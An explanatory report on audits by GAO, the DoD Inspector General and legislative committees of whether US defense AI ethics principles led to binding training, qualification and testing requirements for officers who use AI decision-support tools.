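# Audits of whether defense AI principles reach operators and training

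## The principles, the auditors and the steps between a policy and a user

Since 2020 the United States, the United Kingdom and several of their allies have published principles for the military use of artificial intelligence. These usually include a human-judgment principle, an official statement that people must exercise appropriate judgment or control when forces use a military AI system. Auditors, inspectors general and parliamentary committees have since begun to check whether such statements led to mandatory training, standards that people must meet, or tests of how well people perform with the software.

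A staff officer in the planning cell of a large headquarters might have about an hour before the commander's briefing to accept, change or reject a course of action drafted by a software tool. The draft reads well. It sets out which units move, by which roads and on what day, and it estimates losses. Such a tool is AI decision support, which gives a person estimates, target candidates, summaries or courses of action while the person makes the decision. The officer is a user, which here means a commander, staff officer, analyst or operator who acts on an AI system's output, and not someone who builds, buys or governs the system.

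Evidence that someone had prepared this officer to judge the draft would include a rule that nobody in that post may open the tool without training in how it fails, a record that this officer completed the training and passed an assessment at the end, and test results showing how often officers in that post catch a bad plan. Neither a published principle nor the officer's own confidence would show this.

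The US Department of Defense (the Trump administration also calls it the Department of War) is putting more such tools into headquarters. In June 2026 it announced AI-enabled tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That month a department official said in a statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". If so, much depends on whether the operator can tell a good output from a bad one.

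### The American principles in their own words

The oldest wording comes from DoD Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated copy that the revision left this language unchanged, and that the phrase had been a centerpiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

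"Appropriate" has no official definition. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, noted that the 2023 text again fails to clarify the term. The closest thing to a definition is in a second Congressional Research Service paper (2026). It says a person must assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon may then operate by itself, without manual control or a "human in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with the official's further claim to NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text supports the Congressional Research Service's interpretation. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated by a person, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it sets out an approval process for such weapons.

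The Secretary of Defense then adopted five AI Ethical Principles by memorandum in February 2020: Responsible, Equitable, Traceable, Reliable and Governable. Under "Responsible", the department's personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and stay responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. This principle covers how people behave with AI of any kind, whereas the directive's sentence covers how engineers design weapons. "Traceable" also bears on users, because it calls for "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of the methods for operating it. The staff officer presumably counts as relevant personnel, though the text doesn't specify who does.

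On May 26, 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles and set six priority areas, or tenets, for putting them into practice. The department calls this effort Responsible AI. Her memorandum, cited as Department of Defense (2021), lists:

- Responsible AI governance: oversight and accountability, both across the department and in each component (a military service, agency or command).
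- Warfighter trust: education and training, together with a testing framework that draws on real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics and user feedback.
- AI product and acquisition lifecycle: tools, policies and guidance for managing risk from development through purchase.
- Requirements validation: Responsible AI as part of the formal requirements that a new AI capability has to meet.
- Responsible AI ecosystem: cooperation with universities, industry and allies.
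- AI workforce: recruiting, training and keeping a workforce that is ready for Responsible AI.

Training appears in two of the six tenets, warfighter trust and AI workforce. Neither specifies who must take it or what they should be able to do afterwards. The memorandum sets no deadline for training users, but it does set one for training members of the new Responsible AI Working Council, a coordinating body of representatives from offices across the department. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which then led the department's AI work, had 30 days to train them after receiving their names.

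### Which texts cover a planning tool

Directive 3000.09, which contains the best-known American sentence on human judgment, does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore does not cover a staff officer's use of a tool that drafts courses of action, because the tool is not a weapon. The AI Ethical Principles do cover this use; Hicks wrote that they apply to AI capabilities "of any scale", for warfighting and for business.

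It is harder to say whether the directive covers targeting software. The directive counts a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to cue potential targets to an operator or to rank selected ones, and the operator still decides what to engage. Ranking software inside a missile battery therefore falls under the directive. The same software on a headquarters laptop, sending a list to several units with different weapons, probably does not, though lawyers could dispute what counts as part of a "weapon system". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) did not make this distinction when he asked the department in a June letter how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations.

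### Memorandum, directive, instruction

These documents also differ in force. A DoD directive sets standing policy and assigns duties to named officials. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs it, and it remains in effect until it is cancelled or replaced. An instruction usually turns policy into procedures that people must follow, and the senior official in charge of the subject can sign it. A memorandum has the authority of its signatory and may contain orders with dates, as Hicks's did. But a memorandum like hers is not part of the department's standing directives and instructions, and it tends to lose influence as officials leave and offices change. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had most of the work under her memorandum, closed in 2022, and the CDAO succeeded it. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits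 federal agencies for Congress, describes this history.

In an NPR story published by KJZZ as *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed that review, said the document is a memo, "so it's not a department instruction". She described the tenets as "something that the department has signaled that should be implemented". People who build AI for the department understand that the tenets are important, though they are not rules.

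MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction on software that the department's chief information officer approved in August 2026. Developers remain fully accountable for code that they generate with AI, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. An auditor could pull fifty such changes from a project's files and count the approvals, which isn't possible with a principle that calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

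For weapons, the AI Ethical Principles now have partial backing from a directive as well as the two memoranda. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles and with the Pathway, the department's 2022 Responsible AI strategy, which lists 64 lines of effort. The directive also has clauses on training weapon operators. When the principles apply to a planning tool, they rest on the two memoranda without the directive's backing.

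These policies may change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the human-judgment phrase was still current policy that week. Congress could go further by writing rules into statute, which outranks any directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described a Senate draft that includes provisions on autonomous weapons and separately orders an assessment of how AI use affects the retention of "essential warfighter skills". The draft's passage was uncertain in July 2026.

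### A course on offer and a requirement

A training requirement is a binding rule that named people must complete specified instruction. If the commander orders everyone in the planning cell to finish a two-hour online class on the planning tool before they get a login, that order is a training requirement. If the headquarters only advertises the class, there is no training requirement, even if every officer in the building attends.

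A qualification requirement is a binding rule that a person must show competence to a stated standard before doing a job or using a system. For example, planners might have to find eight of ten planted faults in sample drafts before they may brief a real one. An optional quiz at the end of a class would not count. A qualification requirement differs from training because a person can sit through all of the instruction and still fail to qualify.

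An evaluation requirement is a binding rule that somebody must test how users perform with the system, before or after fielding. An example would be a rule that no new version can go to a headquarters until testers have compared plans from officers who used the tool with plans from officers who did not. A vendor bringing the tool to an exercise, letting planners try it and collecting comment forms does not amount to an evaluation requirement. The test covers the person and the software together, because users can accept a tool's mistakes even when it has passed every technical trial.

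A rule that a human must review an output doesn't ensure that the person can do the job. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar point in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), saying that service members need to understand a system's limits and recognize when they should not hand a decision to it.

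### From a strategy to the officer's desk

Five steps separate a published principle from a prepared user.

1. Strategy. The ministry publishes the principle and, with luck, an intention to train people in it.
2. Assigned task. Somebody gives a named office a piece of work and a date. Representative Don Bacon told a May 2025 hearing that the department had no shortage of leading officials but often too little clarity about which of them is responsible for what, as Military Times reports.
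3. Identified user. The department works out who its users are. It can do this with work roles, coded sets of tasks and skills that tie a person's job to what qualifies them for it. If the officers in the planning cell carry no code for using AI tools, nobody can order all such officers to a course, or count how many have taken it.
4. Training and qualification. A rule obliges those users to take instruction, or to prove competence, or both.
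5. Testing. Someone measures how users perform with the tool and does something about the result.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next, and preparation does not always follow this order in practice. A keen colonel may train a planning cell very well even though no rule requires it, but the practice may end when the colonel leaves.

At any step, an audit may find the requirement present or missing, or no audit may have checked. A report may not mention a step because the auditor was assigned to examine something else, so the omission is easy to misread as good or bad news.

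### Who checks, and what they can compel

GAO is part of the legislative branch and takes up work under a statute, at a committee's request or as directed in a committee report. The 2026 review came from a provision in the Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defense authorization bill. Federal law gives GAO a right to agency records, with some exceptions for intelligence matters. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can sue an agency that refuses to provide them, but GAO cannot order the department to change anything.

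In practice, the harder problem for auditors may be knowing what to ask for. When GAO reviewed generative AI across the government, it could use the lists of AI uses that 11 agencies had submitted. The Department of Defense is exempt from submitting one. For the 2026 review, GAO had a statement from CDAO officials that components had reported 378 uses.

The Department of Defense Inspector General (DoD IG) works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. The President nominates the Inspector General, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The DoD IG has broad access to the department's files and can subpoena documents from contractors. The Secretary may stop an inquiry that touches sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must then be notified. In the 2021 memorandum, Hicks required the Inspector General, among other offices, to send a representative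 to the Working Council. This placed the auditor close to a body it might later have to examine, though that need not compromise anyone.

Legislative committees take testimony more often than they test records. In Congress, the armed services committees can subpoena witnesses, cut funds and write law, but a lone member can only ask for information. Gallego requested answers by June 26, 2026, and the department had no legal duty to meet that deadline. The United Kingdom has its own AI principles for defense, and committees have done much of the checking there. A British select committee may send for "persons, papers and records", but in practice it cannot force a minister to appear, and civil servants who give evidence speak for their ministers. By convention, the government replies to a committee's report within two months.

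The public sees less than any of these bodies do. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### How an auditor builds a finding

American government auditing standards divide a finding into four elements. The criterion is what a law, a policy or accepted good practice calls for. The condition is what the auditor found. The cause is the reason the two differ, and the effect is the harm or risk that results.

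The Responsible AI Working Council is a useful example. A fair criterion is the council's purpose in the 2021 memorandum, "to ensure input and coordination across the Department". The condition, according to Military Times' account of GAO's report, is that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter after it resumed. CDAO officials said the cause was other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. As for the effect, officials from four components told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. Their statements are weaker evidence than a record of a project going wrong. GAO's recommendation follows from the cause and calls for a charter that sets out who does what and how often the council meets.

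The criterion matters most for human judgment. If no rule requires planners to qualify on their tool, an auditor cannot report that the headquarters broke one. The auditor has to judge the missing rule against a weaker criterion, such as a promise in a strategy, which gives the department more room to disagree. Sometimes the missing rule is instead the cause of the problem an auditor reports. In a GAO review of how agencies buy AI, officials at the Department of Defense and three other agencies said they were not prepared to collect lessons from their purchases, because agency policy did not require it. As a result, the agencies missed chances to reuse good contract terms, including terms on testing.

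### What happens to a recommendation

The audited agency answers each recommendation, usually before publication, and the auditor then tracks it. The vocabulary is easy to misread.

| Term | Who uses it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Concur | The agency | It agrees with the recommendation |
| Partially concur | The agency | It accepts part, or accepts the aim and disputes the means |
| Open | GAO | The agency has not yet done enough |
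| Closed, implemented | GAO | GAO judges that the agency's action meets the intent |
| Closed, not implemented | GAO | GAO has stopped tracking it although the agency did not act |
| Resolved | DoD IG | Management has agreed, or proposed action that would deal with the finding |
| Closed | DoD IG | The DoD IG has verified the agreed action |

The DoD IG, which publishes as DoD OIG, reviewed how the CDAO governs and buys AI in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s ...* (2025). When the report was published, one recommendation was closed and another was only resolved. Newcomers may misread "resolved", which means that there is an agreement, though the work may not have begun.

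A recommendation can stay open for years after the department partially agrees to it. GAO recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce, and the department partially concurred. In August 2024 it sent GAO a plan to code the work roles by September 2026 and said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further update, and the recommendation remained open.

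After another recommendation, on AI strategy, the CDAO set up an annual check on whether the department's strategy needs revising, and GAO closed the recommendation after accepting that this met its intent. The closure is good evidence that a process exists, but it doesn't show whether any user works differently because of it, since the recommendation did not cover that.

The department concurred with both recommendations in GAO's October 2026 review, which covered the council's charter and staffing for Responsible AI. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR on October 22 that the department had implemented neither, but that means little only eight days after the review. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO also invited Congress to consider directing the department to act on two earlier recommendations that were still open. One was to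 define who handles which part of AI collaboration, and the other was to assign responsibility and set a timeline for identifying the AI workforce.

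## Ethics and training in defense AI strategies

The US Department of Defense wrote its first AI strategy in 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), the strategy's aims already included using AI lawfully and ethically, building an AI workforce and investing in comprehensive AI training. Three American reviews between 2020 and 2024 examined who had to act on aims like these, by what date, and on whose authority.

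### Principles before a framework

The Inspector General's auditors started work in April 2019, when the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was less than a year old. They had planned to look for weaknesses in how the department governed its AI work, but there was no department-wide governance framework, by which they meant a way to set direction, establish standards and prioritize investments. They instead assessed the center's progress in writing one, and also tested cybersecurity at six AI projects.

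The DoD Inspector General gave the center credit for steps that included ethical principles, the hiring of permanent staff, and new projects on disaster relief and equipment maintenance. Department leaders had asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, to draft the principles in July 2018. The board reported in October 2019, and the department adopted the principles in February 2020. The board had also made 12 recommendations for putting them into practice, including one to assess whether the department was implementing them appropriately. The auditors finished in March 2020, about a month after the adoption, when there was hardly any implementation to assess, so they could confirm little more than that the principles existed.

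Center officials said they had fallen behind on the framework because they lacked the authority to coordinate AI work across the department. Their director received that authority only in October 2019, with a deadline of March 2020 for a formal policy and governance structure, which the center missed. The auditors listed six things that the framework should include:

- a standard definition of AI
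- a reliable way to count AI projects
- a guide to classifying AI data
- a means of sharing data
- standards for legal and privacy questions
- a strategy for collaboration between components with similar projects

The list includes neither user training nor any test of how well people work with the software. The auditors called the list incomplete. They did not examine training, and none of their recommendations mentions it. They interviewed officials who oversaw or managed AI work and, for the cybersecurity tests, project managers, system administrators and security officers. The "users" in the findings are mostly account holders whose sessions should lock after 15 minutes.

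In reply to the recommendation on legal and privacy standards, the department's chief information officer proposed adding "guidance, recommendations, or policies for responsible and ethical development and use" of AI. The auditors kept their original wording because, they said, the change would not affect its substance. The addition would have given them a written commitment on ethical use to follow up later, though a weak one, since almost any document could count as "guidance".

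The disputed definition matters because a rule that users of AI tools must take a course depends on knowing which tools are AI. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager told the auditors that a missile project was an AI project, but the project's manager said it was not. The chief information officer answered that a steering group had already settled on the definition in the 2018 strategy. The auditors pointed out that nobody had told the components about this decision, and they left the recommendation unresolved.

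Officials told GAO in July 2021 that they had closed or resolved the audit's governance recommendations. At about that time, more than a year after the steering group's decision, GAO was surveying officials who ran AI work at 39 defense organizations. Only 24 percent of those who answered said they used the strategy's definition, while 50 percent used a different one from a recent statute.

### How GAO scored the plans

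GAO's March 2022 review is the most systematic assessment of the department's AI strategies. GAO judged whether each document fully, partially or did not include each of ten characteristics that a comprehensive strategy should have. Seven came from GAO's earlier work on strategic planning. The other three, on ethics, workforce and risk, came from federal standards for internal control, the rules for how agencies manage their own operations.

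They scored nine plans. Four covered the whole department and dealt with AI governance, digital modernization, data and AI education. The Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps had one each, and the Navy had two. GAO reported these counts:

| Characteristic | Fully included | Partially included | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and objectives | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mission statement | 8 | 0 | 1 |
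| Workforce | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Organizational roles, responsibilities and coordination | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethical values | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Problem definition, scope and methodology | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Activities, milestones and performance measures | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Resources and investments | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Risk | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Key external factors | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The 2018 strategy, which GAO scored separately, shows the same pattern. It fully included a mission, goals, ethical values and workforce, but only partially included the other six.

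Outsiders cannot fully repeat GAO's scoring because one of the Navy's plans is secret and the Marine Corps plan is restricted. The department issued the Pathway in June 2022, too late for GAO to score it. This gap matters especially for ethics because Hicks's 2021 memorandum had asked for a Responsible AI strategy with actions, metrics and timelines, which most of the nine plans lacked.

### Why naming ethics and workforce was not enough

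The scores for ethics and workforce were high in large part because a document can meet GAO's criteria for them by stating a commitment. Under the internal control standards, management should "demonstrate a commitment" to integrity and ethical values, and to recruiting, developing and retaining competent people. GAO judged that the 2018 strategy fully included ethical values because one of its strategic areas was leadership in military ethics and AI safety, and GAO gave the same kind of reason for workforce.

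The requirement for activities, milestones and performance measures is harder to satisfy. The reviewers looked for the steps that would produce the result and a way to gauge progress, and eight of the nine plans had only part of this.

Under the test that GAO took from the same federal standards, objectives should state what is to be achieved, by whom, how and by when. If a service's plan says only that it will build a workforce ready to use AI responsibly, an auditor can check little beyond whether the plan says so, because training ten people or ten thousand would be consistent with it. A plan would meet the test if it gave the personnel command until October to have every targeting officer pass a set assessment, and required quarterly reports on how many had passed. An auditor could then ask for the roster, the results and the reports, and write a finding if 40 percent of the officers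 were missing from the results.

GAO scored each characteristic for the document as a whole, so even the one plan that fully included milestones may not have had any for ethics or for users. A plan could score well on milestones with a dated schedule for buying computing power. "Workforce" is similarly broad, covering both the engineers who build AI and the officers who act on its output. GAO examined who belongs to the AI workforce in a separate review in 2023.

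Of the nine plans, the 2020 AI Education Strategy comes closest to instruction for users. Congress ordered it, and it includes a curriculum meant to give service members in relevant occupations a basic knowledge of AI. Center officials told GAO they had no plans to update the strategy. Including a curriculum in a strategy does not make the training mandatory, and GAO scored only the document's contents, not how many people took the instruction or what they learned.

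Officials gave reasons for the gaps. An Army official said that performance measures don't usually appear in an Army strategy because such details go into an execute order, the document that directs units to carry out a task. A reviewer who scored only strategies could therefore miss a requirement set in an order, such as one for planners to qualify on a tool. But the official was describing where such details typically go, which doesn't show that any order contained them.

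The Marine Corps said its AI work was not mature enough for milestones. A Navy official said the service had too few AI systems in use to provide the data needed to judge risk. That was plausible in 2019, but a plan can still assign responsibility for collecting the data once it is available. The same official conceded that some actions in the Navy's plan were proposals that nobody carried out.

GAO traced the problem to a lack of instructions. In September 2018 the Deputy Secretary had ordered the military departments to write annexes to the AI strategy without specifying what should be in them. An Air Force official said the service's annex had no section on methodology because the AI strategy didn't have one.

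### What the department did to close the recommendations

GAO made seven recommendations and the department agreed with all of them. By August 2026 GAO had closed six as implemented:

| What GAO asked for | What GAO accepted or is waiting for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance so that future AI strategies have all the characteristics | A new strategy in November 2023 that includes the four principles of GAO's AI accountability framework | Closed |
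| Procedures for reviewing the strategy | Implementation guidance of March 2024, with an annual check | Closed |
| A roadmap for the inventory of AI projects and budgets | A roadmap that the department prepared for the White House budget office | Closed |
| Guidance on outcomes and performance indicators | Outcomes in the 2023 strategy, and a process for developing indicators in the 2024 guidance | Closed |
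| A plan for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI | A roadmap, and alternatives adopted after the department dropped the platform | Closed |
| Common terminology | A lexicon memorandum of September 2023 | Closed |
| Guidance on who does what when organizations collaborate on AI | A directive that officials expect by April 2027 | Open |

Of the recommendations GAO has closed, those on strategy content and on indicators bear most directly on whether an auditor could now check a promise about users. GAO closed the one on strategy content because the new strategy includes the principles of GAO's accountability framework (governance, data, performance and monitoring), which GAO said overlap with the characteristics of a comprehensive strategy. Its explanation gives no new scores, so it is hard to tell whether the 2023 strategy, or the service plans that follow it, would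 do better than 1 in 9 on milestones.

GAO closed its recommendation on indicators based on the 2023 strategy, which says that the department will establish and monitor performance indicators, and the guidance, which describes how. The share of a command's planners who have passed an assessment on their tool would fit that procedure, but GAO's explanation does not show that the department has such an indicator.

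Work on GAO's open recommendation has been delayed repeatedly. In September 2024 officials expected a charter for the CDAO within weeks, followed by a "capstone" directive that would define each component's role in AI collaboration. The charter appeared in November 2024, but the directive had still not been issued by August 2025, when the department realigned the CDAO's office and told the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to update the charter. A year later officials were still coordinating both documents. If they meet the current estimate, the department will define the components' roles five years after GAO recommended it.

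### An office without a charter

The Inspector General's 2024 evaluation explains some of this delay. The evaluators had planned to assess how the CDAO wrote AI strategy and policy and how it bought and developed AI products. They found the policy work so far behind that they dropped the product review to focus on strategy and policy.

In June 2024 three documents were still drafts: the plan for implementing the 2023 strategy, the directive chartering the CDAO, and an accompanying instruction on the department's data and AI activities. The charter had been due on June 1, 2022. Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination a department-wide policy needs and a shortage of staff in the office that publishes such policies. They said the implementation plan was late because the strategy had taken longer than expected.

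Without a charter, the CDAO and the department's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant and so about which of them was responsible for it. DoD OIG also found more than 60 official documents that still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged into the CDAO in 2022. The drafts would have cancelled or absorbed only six of these documents. Duties assigned to a closed office are easy to neglect, but the evaluators described the documents by type and not by subject, so readers can't tell whether those duties included training.

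The evidence of harm is weaker. The evaluators concluded that the department "may not be" implementing AI effectively or getting its full benefits, but they did not identify a project that had suffered because policies were missing.

GAO recommended that the CDAO finish the implementation plan, including definitions of key terms and a way to create performance measures. It also recommended that the office sort out the older documents and then get the directive and the instruction approved. John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, neither agreed nor disagreed. He argued that the signed strategy already gave his office the authority it needed, that guidance was already in circulation, and that the department's "siloed" structure was the real obstacle. GAO replied that it had no evidence for the point about silos. Turner's letter dates the guidance to March 2023, eight months before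 the strategy it was supposed to implement, so GAO's date of March 2024 is presumably correct.

The evaluators closed the first part of the recommendation once they had the final guidance, although it left the key terms to be defined in the instruction. This appears to be the same guidance that GAO accepted when it closed its own recommendations on reviewing the strategy and on indicators. If so, the two auditors' closures rest on one document and are weaker confirmation than they look.

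The second part was resolved but still open when the evaluation came out in November 2024. DoD OIG said it would close this part after verifying that the CDAO had published both the directive and the instruction, with the key terms defined. The charter that GAO recorded that month appears to be the directive. The status of the instruction is less clear, because GAO refers to a capstone directive and DoD OIG to an instruction numbered 8410.dd. These may be the same document, in which case the condition was still unmet in August 2026.

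This evaluation also barely covers users. The evaluators interviewed staff from the CDAO, the chief information officer's organization, the privacy and civil liberties office and the office that manages directives. In the background section, they describe the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO produced under the Pathway to help project teams follow the AI Ethical Principles. The CDAO calls the toolkit a voluntary process, and it sets no standard for the officer who later uses the product. The evaluators did not examine how many teams had used it.

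The evaluators said they would consider a later evaluation of the AI products and services they had set aside. They described its subject as how the CDAO acquires and develops them. Such an evaluation would cover the staff officer with a planning tool only if the evaluators also asked what instruction came with the product and whether anyone had to complete it.

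## Assigned tasks and ten AI projects in GAO's 2026 review

For its October 2026 review, GAO checked how many of the Responsible AI tasks assigned in the department's 2022 Pathway were finished, and surveyed officials about ten AI projects. The department had completed a little over half of the tasks by April 2026. Press accounts of the review do not report which ones, or whether they included the tasks on training users.

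### How the Pathway divides the work

In the Pathway, the U.S. Department of Defense (2022) broke the six tenets into 64 lines of effort. Each is a task, usually described in a sentence or two, with a named lead office. Responsible AI governance has the most lines (16), followed by the AI workforce (13), cooperation with universities, industry and allies (12), warfighter trust (10), products and acquisition (9), and requirements validation (4).

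CDAO officials told GAO that the department takes a "federated" approach. The CDAO writes guidance and provides services such as training, while the components put the guidance into practice and find the people and resources to do so. For training, the CDAO develops standard curricula and each component works them into its own courses. An officer in an Army planning cell would therefore receive the material in an Army course, provided the Army had included it.

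Each organization on the Responsible AI Working Council had to "designate or hire" a Responsible AI lead to run this work. The leads head about a dozen of the lines, including several on user training. CDAO officials told GAO that appointing leads was one of the first lines completed. It was probably one of the easier lines, since a component could give the title to someone who already had a full-time job. The department also promised the leads adequate authority, staff and resources, which would be harder for an auditor to confirm.

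Three units in the CDAO's office support the leads. The Responsible AI Division works on assessment, testing and monitoring, and tries to simplify policy that slows adoption. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from across the department. The Policy Branch writes and adjusts AI policy, and officials said it uses "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare AI uses with existing policy and look for gaps. In principle, a sandbox on planning tools could reveal the lack of a rule on who must train before using those tools.

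### The tasks that concern users

Eleven of the 64 lines bear fairly directly on what users know, or on what they can do when a tool misbehaves:

| Line | Task | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.6 | Give users and developers ways to report concerns about how the department applies its AI Ethical Principles | Component leads |
| 1.2.1 | Report good examples of AI use at least once a year, and identify training and documentation that help operators | Component leads |
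| 1.3.2 | Put Responsible AI, including education and training, into the guidance for planning resources | Under Secretary for Policy |
| 2.1.5 | Keep up a framework for fitting systems to people, and explain how it applies to user training | CDAO |
| 2.2.1 | Require vendors and developers to provide training and manuals before fielding | Component leads |
| 2.2.2 | Require vendors and developers to show a system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Component leads |
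| 2.2.3 | Issue guidance on monitoring fielded systems and on how operators report changes in performance | Program offices and components |
| 6.2.1 | Develop standard curricula for all AI education and training | CDAO |
| 6.2.2 | Build those curricula into the components' own programs | Component leads |
| 6.2.3 | Set education, training and experience standards for AI-related positions | Component leads |
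| 6.2.5 | Explore whether the AI workforce needs annual ethics training | CDAO |

The department's stated goal for warfighter trust is a "standard level of technological familiarity and proficiency" among system operators, which is close to a qualification requirement. But none of the lines under that tenet (2.1.1 to 2.2.3) assigns anyone to define that level or test operators against it. Most of them deal with research, security and testing the technology.

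Line 2.2.1 has the strongest wording of the eleven. Component leads are to "require" vendors and developers to plan, resource and provide training, so that warfighters understand what a tool does, how well it should perform, what its risks are and what harm it could cause. For example, a vendor might supply a planning tool with a good half-day course on where its loss estimates go wrong. But because the duty falls on the vendor, a headquarters could give logins to people who had seen neither the course nor the manual, and the vendor would still have done what the line asks.

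The contract language that is supposed to support it is also weaker. Line 3.1.1 calls for a toolkit for AI buyers, with standard clauses that include "requesting training and documentation from vendors". A vendor can decline such a request or charge for it. An auditor could check whether line 2.2.1 had worked by sampling contracts for decision-support tools, looking for the clause, and asking the receiving units who had attended the training.

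Line 6.2.2 may matter more to users. It calls for components to build the standard curricula into their training, including "initial and mission qualified" programs. Aircrew, for example, must complete qualification training before they fly operational missions. If a service added an hour on the failures of AI target recognition to that training, crews would have to take it, and the service wouldn't need a new rule about AI. This works only for jobs that already have a mandatory course. An officer who moves into a planning cell between other assignments may not have one.

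For line 6.2.3, much depends on what counts as an "AI-related position". A data scientist clearly holds one, but whether the planning officer does depends on how the department defines its AI workforce. GAO's 2023 recommendation on that definition is still open.

Line 6.2.5 is even weaker. The CDAO only has to "explore the need" for annual AI ethics training, similar to the department's existing annual cyber awareness training. It could complete this line by concluding that nobody needs the training. Line 6.2.4, which covers people who buy AI, is more detailed. It raises the possibility of updating their professional certifications and calls for new credentials for those with Responsible AI duties. The Pathway has no equivalent line on credentials for the people who act on an AI system's output.

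None of the lines that would produce training has a due date, although Hicks asked for timelines in her 2021 memorandum. Elsewhere in the Pathway, the department did give component leads a six-month deadline to report significant barriers, such as missing infrastructure for tracing what a system did.

### Twenty-nine unfinished lines

According to Military Times, GAO found that 29 of the 64 lines were incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the department issued the Pathway.

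It is hard to know how bad this is because some tasks have no natural end, such as continuing research into emerging AI topics and coordinating regularly with the intelligence agencies' AI ethics team. Others, such as the one on annual ethics training, end in a decision that may go either way. The count also gives naming a lead, which takes a signature, the same weight as developing a testing framework for the whole department, which takes years. The tasks have no due dates, so an auditor can report that work is unfinished but cannot establish whether it is late.

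Military Times does not break down the 29 incomplete lines by tenet or report who judged each line complete. With 35 lines complete and 29 incomplete, anywhere from none to all of the eleven lines that concern users could be complete. The count therefore suggests that the department has left much of its assigned work unfinished, but it can't be used to judge training either way.

The status of a few lines is clearer, including the naming of leads and line 1.4.2, which required the policy office to update or supplement Directive 3000.09 with guidance on the AI Ethical Principles. The department appears to have done this, since the 2023 version of the directive requires consistency with the principles. This is the clearest example of a line that led to a binding rule, in this case for weapon systems. A comparable result for planners would be an instruction making the curricula from line 6.2.1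 mandatory for named headquarters posts.

The CDAO's task under line 1.1.1 is to "fully staff" its Responsible AI office, but most of the posts were empty in February 2026.

The department also planned a better measure than a count. Under lines 1.1.3 and 1.1.4, the CDAO and the component leads were to develop metrics for Responsible AI adoption, including progress on each line, and report the results. With those reports, an auditor could look up line 6.2.2 for the Navy, ask for the course outlines, and check them for the standard material.

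### Three people and a council without a charter

The department authorized ten positions for the Responsible AI Division in 2023, according to the NPR story that KJZZ published. In February 2026, three of them were filled. With 378 reported AI use cases, that made 126 for each person in the division, compared with about 38 at full staffing. The ratio is only a rough guide to the workload, because the division does not have to review every project itself.

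CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when it moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Pathway names the Deputy Secretary's office as the final point of escalation for problems that the components could not solve. The move puts another layer between a component lead and that office, though it need not weaken Responsible AI.

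A shortage of staff in this division affects project teams first. The division helps manage education on the department's Responsible AI guidelines, and officials in GAO's survey said more access to people who know those guidelines would help them. The effect on operators is less direct. Owen Daniels, the Georgetown analyst, told Military Times that the shortfall could make it harder to build AI literacy throughout the force. This is plausible, since the CDAO leads the work on standard curricula, and components cannot add these to their courses until someone has written them. But it is one expert's expectation, and the article includes no measurement of literacy.

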